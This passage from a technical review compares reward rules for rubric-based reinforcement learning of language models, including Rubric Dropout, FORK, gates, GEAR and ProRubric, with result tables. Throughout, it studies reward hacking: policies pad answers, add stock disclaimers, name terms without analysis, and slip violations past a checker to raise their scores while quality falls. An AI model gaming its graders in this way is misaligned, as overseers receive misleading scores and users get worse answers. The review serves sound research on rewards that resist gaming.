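| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The policy's responses became more complete but worse in every other respect. A better training judge reduced the decline in overall quality but did not eliminate it. In the medical run, quality fell by 2.26 points with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and by 0.95 with GPT-OSS-120B, though these figures seem to come from a slightly different evaluation. In science, the better judge reduced the decline from 1.65 points to 0.31, but the trained policy still won only 37.6 per cent of comparisons.

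The same policy showed a milder version of the pattern on HealthBench prompts, which weren't in its training data. Completeness rose by 0.84 points, conciseness fell by 1.38, and overall quality fell by 0.24.

### Why rubrics reward length

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 12,956 criteria by whether they required something to be present or absent, counting "contains no incorrect statements" as an absence criterion. Presence criteria carried 90.2 per cent of the weight and absence criteria 8.6 per cent. The table gives the share of criteria that responses met before and after training.

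| What the criterion requires | Share of weight | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| A safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| A mention of some topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| A list of particular items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| A specific statement | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| A style or format | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| No incorrect statements | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| Leaving something out | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |

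The argument from unequal difficulty predicts roughly this result. Disclaimers such as "Consult a healthcare provider" fit almost any medical answer, and they improved the most. Specific statements, which require medical knowledge, improved much less despite having about half of the total weight. The evidence is only correlational, though, because nobody varied the mix of criteria.

Listing what a good response contains is easier than listing everything that could be wrong with it. A rubric writer can turn each fact in a good answer into a criterion, but an answer can be misleading, bloated or off the point in too many ways to list. Even in HealthBench's physician-written rubrics, presence criteria have 76.1 per cent of the weight.

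An absence criterion is also a weak deterrent because it is usually pass-or-fail. Under "contains no incorrect statements", a response with ten false statements gets the same penalty as a response with one. Before training, responses already failed about 64 per cent of these criteria, so in most cases further errors couldn't lower the score.

Suppose a rubric has a total weight of 30, and an extra sentence has a 10 per cent chance of meeting a criterion with a weight of 1. Adding the sentence raises the expected reward by 0.1/30, or about 0.003. If the response has already failed any criterion on concision, nothing offsets this small gain, so the best strategy is to keep adding sentences until the response reaches the length limit.

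The policy sees only the user's prompt, so it also has to guess what each rubric contains. When Mahmoud and colleagues put the rubric in the prompt, the untrained model scored 0.75 on the medical questions, compared with 0.25 without it. Training with GPT-4o-mini never raised the score without the rubric above 0.38. The model could therefore meet most of the criteria if it knew them, and writing more is an obvious way to cover more possible criteria when it doesn't.

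Responses got much longer, from 2,086 characters to 5,778. For a given prompt, checkpoints that met more presence criteria tended to write longer responses (correlation 0.53), but meeting more absence criteria had no such relationship with length. Checkpoints that met more presence criteria also tended to make more incorrect claims, but not a higher share of them, which suggests that the extra errors came mostly from making more claims.

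### Dropping criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes randomly removing a fraction f of each prompt's criteria at every training step, keeping at least three, and calculating the usual weighted average from the rest. All the responses in a group are scored on the same criteria, so their rewards remain comparable. The method is meant to stop the policy from relying on a stock phrase to earn credit every time.

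They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6 also scored the models' responses on two tests with different prompts and rubrics, HealthBench-Hard and ResearchQA (a set of research questions). Without dropout, the HealthBench-Hard score that Claude gave the largest model peaked at 31.2 around step 240 and then fell, while the score GPT-4o-mini gave it kept rising to 72. The table gives Claude's average scores over steps 400 to 600.

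| Test | Model size | No dropout | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench-Hard | 8B | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| | 4B | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| | 1.7B | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| ResearchQA | 8B | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| | 4B | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| | 1.7B | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

The gains on ResearchQA are fairly convincing because they appear at every size. The gains on HealthBench-Hard are small compared with the variation between runs. When Yang and colleagues repeated the 4B medical run that dropped half of the criteria, it scored 23.1, slightly below the run without dropout. They trained nearly all the other configurations only once.

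Dropout slows the decline but doesn't prevent it. On ResearchQA, the 8B model without dropout peaked at 67.5, about ten points above the later average with dropout. A developer who can occasionally check the model with a stronger judge would do better to stop training near the peak.

Block Dropout, a variant, removes similarly worded criteria as a group. If a rubric repeats a requirement three times and each criterion has an independent 50 per cent chance of removal, all three disappear only 12.5 per cent of the time. Removing them as a block raises this to 50 per cent. Block Dropout scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout in the six comparisons that Yang and colleagues report, but ordinary dropout scored 1.1 points higher in the earlier pair of 4B medical runs.

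They also tried increasing the weights of criteria on which the responses in a group differed most. This scored 27.0 on HealthBench-Hard, below the 28.2 for unchanged weights, though this result again comes from a single run.

Dropout is unlikely to restore concision. Let u be a response's advantage before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. If each criterion has the same chance f of removal, then averaged over the random choices,

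E[u with dropout] = (1 − f) × u

Dropout therefore makes the updates noisier, especially for responses that depend on one heavily weighted criterion, but doesn't change which responses the reward favours on average. If presence criteria have 90 per cent of the weight in the full rubric, they still have about 90 per cent on average after dropout. Yang and colleagues measured how well responses met criteria but did not report ratings of concision.

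### Rewarding precision

Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, address the missing penalty directly. They point out that a rubric score resembles recall, the share of the desired content that a response includes. It says little about precision, the share of the response that is worth including. Their reward, FORK, combines the two:

1. A language model splits the response into units of about one sentence, leaving out greetings and headings.
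2. For each criterion that the response meets, a judge identifies the units that help to meet it. Those units share one credit equally.
3. The judge sets a threshold, and a unit counts as necessary if its total credit reaches the threshold.
4. The judge separately decides whether each unit is factually correct.
5. Precision, P, is the share of units that are both necessary and correct. Recall, R, is the usual rubric score.

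The reward is a weighted harmonic mean of precision and recall:

reward = (1 + β²) P R / (β² P + R)

With β = 1, precision and recall count equally, and a higher β favours recall. Suppose the landlord's rubric requires the time the water goes off, the time it returns, advice to fill a kettle, and an apology. A notice with one sentence for each has a precision, recall and reward of 1. If it apologises twice, each apology gets half a credit. With a threshold of 0.6, neither apology counts as necessary, so precision falls to 3/5 while recall stays at 1, and the reward falls to 0.75. The ordinary rubric score would be 1 for both notices.

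Ryu and colleagues used the same medical prompts and starting model as Mahmoud and colleagues, but a different judge. They compared FORK with several alternatives, including one in which a language model increased the weights of the absence criteria. Another added two general criteria to every rubric, requiring every part of the response to be necessary and every claim to be correct. A third dropped the rubric score and rewarded responses that a judge preferred to the base model's, based on coverage, necessity and correctness together.

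The last two columns show how often GPT-5.4, without a rubric, preferred the trained policy's response to the base model's.

| Reward | Recall | Precision | Length in characters | Wins, medical test | Wins, HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 22.6 | 46.6 | 2,432 | | |
| Ordinary rubric score | 35.7 | 25.5 | 9,195 | 3.1% | 7.1% |
| Heavier weights on absence criteria | 36.4 | 24.2 | 9,106 | 8.5% | 6.3% |
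| Two general criteria added | 37.6 | 27.6 | 8,457 | 4.3% | 18.5% |
| Judge's overall preference | 27.5 | 47.5 | 3,584 | 65.4% | 71.6% |
| FORK, β = 1 | 32.5 | 53.2 | 3,533 | 68.0% | 74.1% |

Giving more weight to the criteria on what to avoid barely changed length and slightly lowered precision. This is probably because nearly all of the long responses failed these criteria, so the extra weight rarely affected the update. Cutting half of the padding would not have increased the reward, whereas under FORK the reward rises with every needless sentence the policy cuts. The paper doesn't report how much the weights increased, so a larger increase from the start of training might work better.

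FORK loses some coverage, with recall about three points lower than with the ordinary rubric score. Setting β to 1.25 brought recall back to 35.8, with a precision of 49.0. FORK also only partly preserves concision, which GPT-5.4 rated 5.58 for the base model, 4.49 for FORK and 1.14 for the ordinary rubric score.

Rewarding the judge's overall preference produced win rates close to FORK's without splitting responses into units. FORK's main advantage over this simpler method is higher recall.

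FORK also depends on a good rubric, perhaps more than the ordinary score does, because it counts a sentence as necessary only if it helps to meet a criterion. If the rubric doesn't mention washing machines, a useful warning not to start one at 8:50 counts as padding. FORK therefore penalises content that the rubric's author didn't think of, which the ordinary score only ignores. This matters because, as Zhang and colleagues found, model-written rubrics miss many of the criteria that experts include.

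### Are rubric-free judges biased towards short answers?

Judges without a rubric have biases too, and the instructions in these experiments may have favoured the base model. Mahmoud and colleagues told the judges to pay special attention to factual errors and to score a long list with several errors lower than a shorter, fully accurate response. Padding could also count twice, since it lowered both the conciseness and relevance ratings. All three judges had the same instructions, so their agreement doesn't rule out this bias.

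Ryu and colleagues used these instructions for their main results, then repeated some comparisons on the medical test using instructions from another paper. Two rows below show variants of FORK that measure precision with criteria written for each prompt, before or during training.

| Reward | Length in characters | Wins, original instructions | Wins, other instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| FORK, β = 1 | 3,533 | 68.0% | 84.8% |
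| Judge's overall preference | 3,584 | 65.4% | 80.8% |
| FORK with criteria written before training | 6,748 | 20.7% | 88.6% |
| FORK with criteria written during training | 6,699 | 14.3% | 65.2% |

Changing the instructions turned a policy that lost about four in five comparisons into one that won nearly nine in ten. Its responses were longer than those of Mahmoud and colleagues' trained policy. Ryu and colleagues left the ordinary rubric score out of this test because its win rates were already so low, but the two variants that improved most had also started with very low win rates. So it is unclear whether policies trained on ordinary rubric scores would still lose to the base model under other instructions.

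Some of the damage is obvious without a judge. In one example from Ryu and colleagues, a user asks whether allergies cause coughing. The policy trained on the ordinary rubric score gives an answer, signs off as Qwen, and then answers again at greater length, recommending the same antihistamines both times. Language models used as judges often favour longer responses, so judging instructions that stress accuracy and brevity may partly correct that bias.

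Neither paper reports comparisons by human readers, which would help settle the question. Mahmoud and colleagues checked their panel against medical and science experts only on whether responses met individual criteria. This check supports their results on mistaken credits, but it doesn't show which of the two answers a doctor or patient would prefer.

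## Reward rules that do not let one criterion pay for another

Under a weighted average, a policy that misses the most important point can make up the lost reward by including several easy ones. Developers can limit this compensation by changing the rule that combines the scores.

### Compensation in the tenants' notice

This time, give each of the landlord's three hard constraints a weight of 1. Telling tenants what they need to know gets a weight of 2, while courtesy and containing nothing needless get 1 each, for a total of 7. To keep the arithmetic simple, a notice either meets a principle or fails it. Now compare three notices:

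- The indiscreet notice names the contractor but is otherwise perfect.
- The incomplete notice meets every constraint and is courteous and spare, but doesn't say when the water will return.
- The empty notice has three bullet points that all read "Water". It meets every constraint and none of the principles.

| Rule | Indiscreet | Incomplete | Empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.43 |
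| Weighted average, constraints raised to weight 5 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| Gate on the constraints | 0 | 0.71 | 0.43 |
| Gate, with credit for principles only | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |

The weighted average is higher for the indiscreet notice (6/7) than for the incomplete one (5/7), even though the landlord would refuse to put up the indiscreet notice. Raising each constraint's weight to 5 puts the incomplete notice ahead, 17/19 to 14/19. The three principles are worth only 4 points together, so a notice that breaks a constraint can no longer outscore one that meets all three.

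But the principles' share of the total weight falls from 57 to 21 per cent, and the empty notice now scores higher than the indiscreet one as well. In a group where half of the notices name the contractor, half fail each principle, and the criteria are uncorrelated, raising the ban's weight from 1 to 5 also raises its share of the variance in the reward from 14 to 81 per cent, so the policy will learn little else until it has learned not to name the contractor.

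### Gates

A gate multiplies the reward by 0 if the response breaks a constraint and by 1 otherwise. With the weights unchanged, the indiscreet notice scores 0, however good the rest of it is, and the incomplete notice keeps its score of 0.71.

This stops a response from making up for a broken constraint by scoring well on the principles, but obeying the constraints can still make up for a low score on the principles. The empty notice earns 0.43 for obeying three rules, while the indiscreet notice, which would be far more useful to tenants, earns nothing. One solution is to treat the constraints as conditions and give credit only for the principles, as in the last row of the table. IntentCheck adds another condition, that a judge must find that the response does the task.

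A gate also gives minor and severe failures the same score. A notice of 121 words gets the same 0 as one of 400 words that names the contractor twice, which is a mistake if the landlord only meant "keep it short". Gates therefore suit criteria that really are non-negotiable.

Yu and colleagues built gates into RLR³, Huawei's system for questions about images. Its rubrics label each criterion either essential or additional, and the reward is

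R = m_content × m_format × Σ w_k s_k

The content mask, m_content, is 0 if the response scores below 0.5 on any essential criterion, or if it gets only partial credit on two or more of them. The format mask, m_format, is 0 if the response gets stuck in a loop or mixes languages. Additional criteria can therefore raise the reward only if the response does well enough on the essential ones.

Before applying the masks, the system rescales each criterion's scores within the group. A program that compares texts might give more than 0.9 both to a transcription with one mistake and to one with ten, which leaves little difference for training to use. Rescaling stretches the scores over a range that depends on a threshold, taken here as 0.5:

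- If all the scores are at or above the threshold and they differ, the range is 0.5 to 1.
- If the lowest is below the threshold and the highest is above it, the range is 0 to 1.
- If the lowest is below the threshold and none is above it, the range is 0 to 0.5.

The limits prevent rescaling from giving full marks to any response in a group where every response failed. But the masks use the rescaled scores, so they can penalize good responses and miss poor ones. Suppose four transcriptions score 0.90, 0.94, 0.96 and 0.98 on an essential criterion. These scores become 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and 1, so three good transcriptions get only partial credit. If the same happens on a second essential criterion, a response with 0.96 on both gets no reward. In a group with scores of 0.1 and 0.3, the 0.3 becomes 0.5 and is not masked.

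Only finely graded scores cause this problem. This threshold leaves the judge's scores of 0, 0.5 and 1 unchanged. The comparison with ordinary RLVR changed several things at once, so it is hard to tell how much the masks help.

### Strict criteria inside one dimension

*RUBAS*, which trains agents to use tools safely, limits a violation's direct effect to one part of the reward. Its criteria fall into four dimensions: which tools the agent calls, what information it passes to them, whether its final response is safe, and how helpful it is. Each dimension normally scores between −1 and 1, but if the agent breaks a criterion marked as strict, that criterion's dimension gets a penalty score instead. The reward is a weighted average of the four scores.

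Good scores on other dimensions can therefore make up for the penalty. For legitimate but risky requests, the weights are 2.5 for tools, 2 for the information passed to them, 1.5 for the response and 2.5 for helpfulness. Suppose the penalty is −1. An agent that calls a forbidden tool but does everything else perfectly gets

(−2.5 + 2 + 1.5 + 2.5) / 8.5 = 0.41

An agent that obeys every safety rule but is completely unhelpful also gets 0.41. A larger penalty would separate the two, but the developer would have to choose its size, which is the same problem as choosing a weight.

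The experiments also include a stricter reward for comparison. On a harmful request, the agent earned 1 only if it refused and called no tools. On a risky request, it earned 1 only if it called at least one tool and every tool it called was safe. The table gives average risk on four safety benchmarks (lower is better) and accuracy at calling software functions.

| Model | Reward | Average risk | Function calling |
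|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 52.7 | 83.7 |
| | All or nothing | 24.2 | 80.8 |
| | RUBAS | 15.9 | 79.5 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | None | 37.1 | 68.4 |
| | All or nothing | 24.6 | 0.0 |
| | RUBAS | 28.2 | 71.0 |

The all-or-nothing reward destroyed GLM-4.7-Flash's ability to call functions in all three training runs. This suggests that partial credit makes training more stable. However, RUBAS also includes checks that are missing from the all-or-nothing reward, such as checks on the information passed to tools, and these may explain part of the difference.

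### Credit that depends on another criterion

Meeting some criteria does little good unless the response also meets another one. In a notice about a water shutoff, advice to fill a kettle isn't much help if the notice never says when the water will be off. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, point out that a weighted sum still gives credit in such cases. It can also apply an undeserved penalty. For example, a deduction for omitting a medical disclaimer makes sense mainly when the response gives medical advice.

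In their method, GEAR, a model draws a graph of these dependencies for each rubric before training. An arrow runs from a parent criterion to a child that depends on it. Each arrow has a retention factor λ, the share of the child's credit that remains if the response fails the parent. The factor is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one, and 0 for a condition that determines whether the child applies.

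If p_i is the judge's score on criterion i and q_j is the adjusted score of a parent j, the adjusted score of criterion i is

q_i = p_i × Π_j [q_j + (1 − q_j) λ_ji]

The reward is the usual weighted sum, with q in place of p. Suppose the judge scores the notice 0.9 for its kettle advice but only 0.4 for stating the times. If stating the times is a strong prerequisite, the advice score falls to 0.9 × (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2), or about 0.47. A hard gate that required at least 0.5 for stating the times would reduce it to 0.

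Lv and colleagues trained two models on medical conversations, writing tasks and legal problems. The table gives the average score over the three areas and three training runs.

| Reward rule | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| Same graph, hard gates | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| Weighted sum, conditions written into the criteria | 69.9 | 70.4 |
| GEAR | 72.6 | 73.9 |

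Hard gates did worse than no gates. Lv and colleagues suggest that this is because they discard valid partial credit when the judge's scores are noisy. That is plausible, but these gates seem to have been unusually harsh, and more lenient ones might have done better. Even when the judge gave both parent and child at least 0.5, the gates kept only 19 per cent of the child's credit. A gate that opened at 0.5 would have kept all of it unless another criterion further up the graph had failed, and 70 per cent of dependent criteria have only one parent.

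The third row shows that writing the condition into the criterion itself ("advises tenants to store water, and gives the times") gave more than half of GEAR's improvement with an ordinary weighted sum and without a graph.

Human evaluators also preferred GEAR's responses to those from models trained with the sum in 73 per cent of comparisons that weren't ties. They rated how well the responses fitted the rubric, not whether the medical or legal content was correct.

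GEAR still lets unrelated criteria compensate for each other. Courtesy doesn't depend on keeping the contractor's name out, so an accurate graph would leave the indiscreet notice with a reward of 6/7. The landlord's developer could add a strong arrow from every constraint to every principle, which would cut that reward to 2.8/7, or 0.40, while the incomplete notice kept its 5/7. But the arrows would then represent priorities instead of dependencies.

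The graph can also be wrong. People checked 180 of its arrows and judged 92 per cent valid, but this check couldn't show how many were missing.

### Strict priorities

A developer can also rank the criteria by priority and compare responses on the highest one first, using the next only to break a tie. If the constraints come first, the incomplete notice beats the indiscreet one, and the principles matter only between notices that do equally well on the constraints. OpenRubrics uses a similar idea when it has its judge look for a "gatekeeper" criterion first.

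GRPO needs a numerical reward for each response, so a ranking of responses has to be converted into numbers. One option is to use each response's rank within its group as its reward. Another is to give each criterion more weight than all lower-priority criteria combined, as the weight of 5 did for the constraints. These weights grow quickly, and ten pass-or-fail criteria in strict order would need something like 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512.

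Strict priorities work poorly with graded scores because such scores rarely tie. If helpfulness comes first and the judge gives two notices 0.81 and 0.80, the 0.01 difference outweighs every other criterion, even though it may be noise. The developer can avoid this by treating every score above some level as good enough, which makes the criterion pass-or-fail.

Always putting constraints first can also serve the user badly. A one-word reply such as "config" scores higher than a full explanation that repeats a word once too often. This order makes sense for a rule against helping with dangerous requests, but much less sense for most format rules.

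### A limit on the violation rate

In constrained optimisation, the developer sets a limit on how often the policy may break a constraint, and training finds the weight needed to stay within it. Let P be a notice's points for principles and C the number of constraints it breaks. The aim is to

maximise E[P] subject to E[C] ≤ d

where d is the limit. In practice, the policy trains on the reward P − λC. The multiplier λ acts as the weight on violations, and after each batch the algorithm adjusts it:

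λ ← max(0, λ + η (average C − d))

Here η controls the size of the adjustment. The indiscreet notice earns 4 − λ and the incomplete one earns 2, so the incomplete notice scores higher once λ exceeds 2. Suppose λ starts at 1, η is 2, and the limit is 0.05 violations per notice. If the next three batches average 0.30, 0.25 and 0.20 violations per notice, λ rises to 1.5, 1.9 and then 2.2. If violations later drop below the limit, λ falls.

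*Safe RLHF* (2023), by Dai, Pan and colleagues, used this method to train a chatbot, with one model scoring helpfulness and another scoring harm. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (2023), Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues applied it to reward hacking. For each reward model, they estimated the score above which responses stopped getting better, then used multipliers to keep the policy from going past it.

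MetaRubric's adjustable weights work in a related way, but they respond to how a group of criteria compares with the average, so they don't enforce a limit.

The main weakness is that the limit applies to the average, not to each response. If one landlord in ten forbids naming the contractor, the policy can ignore half of these bans and still have only 0.05 violations per notice. It will tend to break the rule where obeying it would lower the reward most. Setting a separate limit for each kind of constraint helps, but estimating each violation rate then requires enough data of that kind.

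A limit of zero doesn't solve this either. Under the update rule, λ can then never fall, and it keeps rising as long as the checker reports any violations, including false positives. At any given moment, λ is also just a weight, so the indiscreet notice still gets the higher reward while λ is below 2. The method is therefore suitable for limiting something like the rate of needless refusals, but less suitable when a single violation could do serious harm.

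### ProRubric: criteria that count only together

The most detailed evidence on compensation between criteria comes from *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a September 2026 paper. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical prompts and measured its coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's detailed rubrics, which resemble the ones used in training. Appropriateness is the score on separate physician-written criteria that were not used in training, such as whether the response clearly states an emergency referral.

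With a weighted sum as the reward, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. For the prompt "My baby has a fever", the trained policy wrote about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was that the response shouldn't bury the referral in verbose text.

Their alternative, ProRubric, has a language model sort the 20 to 30 criteria for each prompt into two to five dimensions. In medical triage, these are ruling out emergencies, choosing tests, and deciding where the patient should go next. A dimension counts only if the response meets all of its criteria:

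S_k = Π q_i, over the criteria i in dimension k

R = Σ W_k S_k / Σ W_k

Here q_i is 1 if the response complies with criterion i and 0 if it doesn't, and W_k is the total weight of the criteria in the dimension. If the response meets each criterion independently with probability p_i, the gain in expected reward from raising p_i is

∂E[R]/∂p_i = (W_k / Σ W) × Π p_j, over the other criteria j in the dimension

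Suppose one dimension of the landlord's rubric has a weight of 3 out of 7 and contains three criteria. The policy includes the shut-off time in 90 per cent of notices, advice on storing water in 50 per cent, and the time the water returns in 20 per cent.

| Criterion | How often met | Gain under the sum | Gain when grouped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time the water goes off | 90% | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| Advice on storing water | 50% | 0.14 | 0.08 |
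| Time the water returns | 20% | 0.14 | 0.19 |

When the criteria are summed, all three improvements raise the reward equally. When they are grouped, improving the return time raises it the most, because the return time is usually what is missing. But if the policy included the return time and the advice in only 2 per cent of notices each, improving either one would raise the reward by less than 0.01. A dimension with two difficult criteria therefore rewards the policy very little for improving on either one.

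ProRubric also ends the description of each dimension with a failure clause, which names a fault that makes the dimension fail regardless of what else the response contains, such as delaying urgent care. A clause for the landlord's notice might be "fails if tenants have to search for the times". Such clauses can cover faults missing from the original criteria.

For each dimension, the judge reads a one-paragraph description and returns a single yes or no, rather than scoring each criterion and multiplying the results. The reward still adds up the dimensions, so a response can make up for failing one by passing another.

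### Testing a reward before training

Before training, the researchers edited the model's answers to 300 medical prompts and measured how each edit changed the reward. Any developer could do this with few resources. The table gives the changes in points out of 100. The middle column uses ProRubric's groups but keeps the original wording of the criteria and has no failure clauses.

| Edit | Weighted sum | Grouped, original wording | ProRubric |
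|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase the answer | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |
| Name a relevant item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
| Meet a criterion in part | +2.2 | +1.1 | +3.3 |
| Recommend a needless, risky test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Remove the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |

A paraphrase shouldn't change the reward, so differences of about a point mean little. Under the weighted sum, naming an item raised the reward by 7.3 points, and removing the most important advice barely lowered it. A policy could therefore increase its reward by dropping the advice and mentioning a few medical terms. Grouping the criteria removed the gain from naming an item, and ProRubric also penalised the needless test.

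ProRubric still deducted only 2.2 points for removing the key advice, a small penalty for losing the most important part of an answer. Many answers had probably already failed that dimension, so they could lose no more points on it. The test shows that ProRubric reduces what an answer gains from padding, but not that it does much to discourage leaving out essential advice.

### What happened in training

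The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B with different versions of the reward, three times each.

| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage | Length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria tripled | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
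| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 | 10,600 |
| ProRubric with partial credit | 36.3 | 35.1 | 11,500 |
| ProRubric with one dimension | 36.9 | 33.5 | 9,600 |

Reweighting didn't help, but it was only tested in a mild form. If a rubric has 30 equally weighted criteria and the weight of a critical one is tripled, any four others still outweigh it. To rule out compensation, its weight would have to exceed the combined weight of all the others. Shorter responses didn't help much either, which suggests that length alone wasn't the cause.

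Grouping the criteria without rewording them raised appropriateness by 8.9 points, about a third of what it had lost under the weighted sum. This is good evidence that the aggregation rule matters. ProRubric's rewritten dimensions and failure clauses added a further 1.9 points, less than the typical variation between runs.

The improvement doesn't seem to come from strictness. ProRubric did about as well when the judge could give partial credit for a dimension, and so did implicit aggregation, which uses one overall score. The only thing these versions have in common is that none of them scores each criterion separately and adds up the results.

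All of them remained far below the untrained model on appropriateness. According to the paper, ProRubric's remaining loss occurs because it still adds up the dimensions, which rewards extra material. But the version with one dimension has nothing to add up, and it scored only 36.9, so compensation can't be the whole explanation.

A lenient judge may also contribute. The researchers compared the main evaluator's verdicts with those of a judge from the same family as the training judge. After training with the weighted sum, the second judge passed the response and the main evaluator failed it on nearly half of all the physicians' criteria, up from about a quarter before training.

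Some of the other results are at least as useful to a developer as the main comparison:

- Appropriateness fell early. In repeat runs, the weighted sum lowered it from 55.8 to 35.9 within 50 steps. ProRubric was still at 50.3 by then, but it ended at 35.3.
- With a KL penalty of 0.01, ProRubric reached 48.0 on appropriateness and 30.5 on coverage. The weighted sum with the same penalty reached only 27.9 and 27.7.
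- Adding one criterion, which asked the response to answer the question, stay in scope and suit the user, raised the weighted sum's appropriateness to 34.2 and ProRubric's to 43.1. The researchers don't count this as part of their method, because it is so close to what the physicians' criteria measure.
- Ordinary fine-tuning on good responses, without reinforcement learning, scored 66.3 on appropriateness, with about the same coverage as ProRubric. The cost was lower scores on medical and science exams.

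Language models assigned the scores. The main evaluator, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, agreed with physicians almost as well as physicians agreed with one another (0.62 against 0.65 on a scale up to 1), but did clearly worse on complex responses. A second evaluator, GPT-5.6-luna, also scored simple grouping above the weighted sum (22.4 against 14.4), but it scored ProRubric slightly below simple grouping, at 20.3. When the two evaluators compared answers without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro usually chose ProRubric's over the untrained model's, while GPT-5.6-luna usually chose the untrained model's.

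### Other subjects

The researchers repeated the comparison in three other areas. In all of them, they measured appropriateness by four general criteria: whether a response answers the main request first, suits the user, leaves out unhelpful material and is clear about uncertainty. The table gives the change from the untrained model.

| Subject | Weighted sum | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 |
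| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 |

In dialogue, as in medicine, changing only the aggregation rule recovered most of the points that ProRubric recovered. In science, it recovered at most 3.2 points, while ProRubric recovered 7.5, so the rewritten descriptions seem to matter there.

Science rubrics also require work such as deriving a threshold energy, so merely naming an item left the reward unchanged in 195 of 300 answers. But the weighted sum still rewarded correct material that nobody had requested, which made the answers less focused. It isn't clear why writing improved under both rewards.

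Users sometimes want breadth. On ResearchQA, which rewards thorough answers to research questions, the model trained on the weighted sum scored 62.9 and the one trained with ProRubric scored 61.1.

### What strictness costs

A strict rule gives many responses the same reward, and GRPO learns nothing from a group in which all the rewards are equal. Suppose the policy meets each of the landlord's three constraints 40 per cent of the time, independently. Only 6.4 per cent of notices then get through a gate on all three. In a group of eight, the chance that none does is

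(1 − 0.064)^8 = 0.59

so about 59 per cent of groups teach the policy nothing. The version of ProRubric with one dimension had this problem, with identical rewards in 63 to 66 per cent of its groups. That is about what one would expect if one response in 20 passed. It may also be why this version had lower coverage than the others.

Guo and colleagues chose prompts on which some responses pass and others fail, which can reduce the waste. Yu and colleagues kept prompts on which at least one of eight responses failed an essential criterion. This removes prompts that are too easy but keeps those on which every response fails.

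Another remedy is to give some credit to notices that fail the gate. A notice that breaks a constraint could get the share of constraints it meets, while one that meets them all gets 1 plus its average on the principles. The indiscreet notice would get 0.67, the incomplete one 1.5, and a notice that broke all three constraints 0. The policy could then learn to break fewer constraints even from groups in which every notice fails. However, the empty notice would get 1, so the gate would also need a criterion that the empty notice fails, such as giving both times.

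Strict rules also increase the effect of the judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly fails 5 per cent of the criteria that a response meets, a perfect response loses 5 per cent of its reward on average under a sum with equal weights. If a response must pass every criterion to earn any reward, and the mistakes are independent, 40 per cent of perfect responses get nothing when there are ten criteria, and 79 per cent get nothing when there are 30.

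This may explain why hard gates did so badly in the GEAR experiments while ProRubric's all-or-nothing dimensions did fairly well. GEAR's gates relied on a separate score for each criterion, so one scoring mistake could remove the credit for several others. ProRubric's judge gave a single verdict on each dimension, so it had fewer chances to make a mistake. But the two studies used different models, judges and rubrics, so this is only a guess.

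A gate also increases the reward the policy gains when the checker misses a violation. Suppose the indiscreet notice replaces the firm's name with "the plumber from the shop on the corner", and the checker misses it. The miss raises the reward from 6/7 to 1 under the original weighted average, but from 0 to 1 under the gate, a gain seven times as large. A developer who puts a gate on a criterion should therefore test that check more thoroughly than any other in the rubric.
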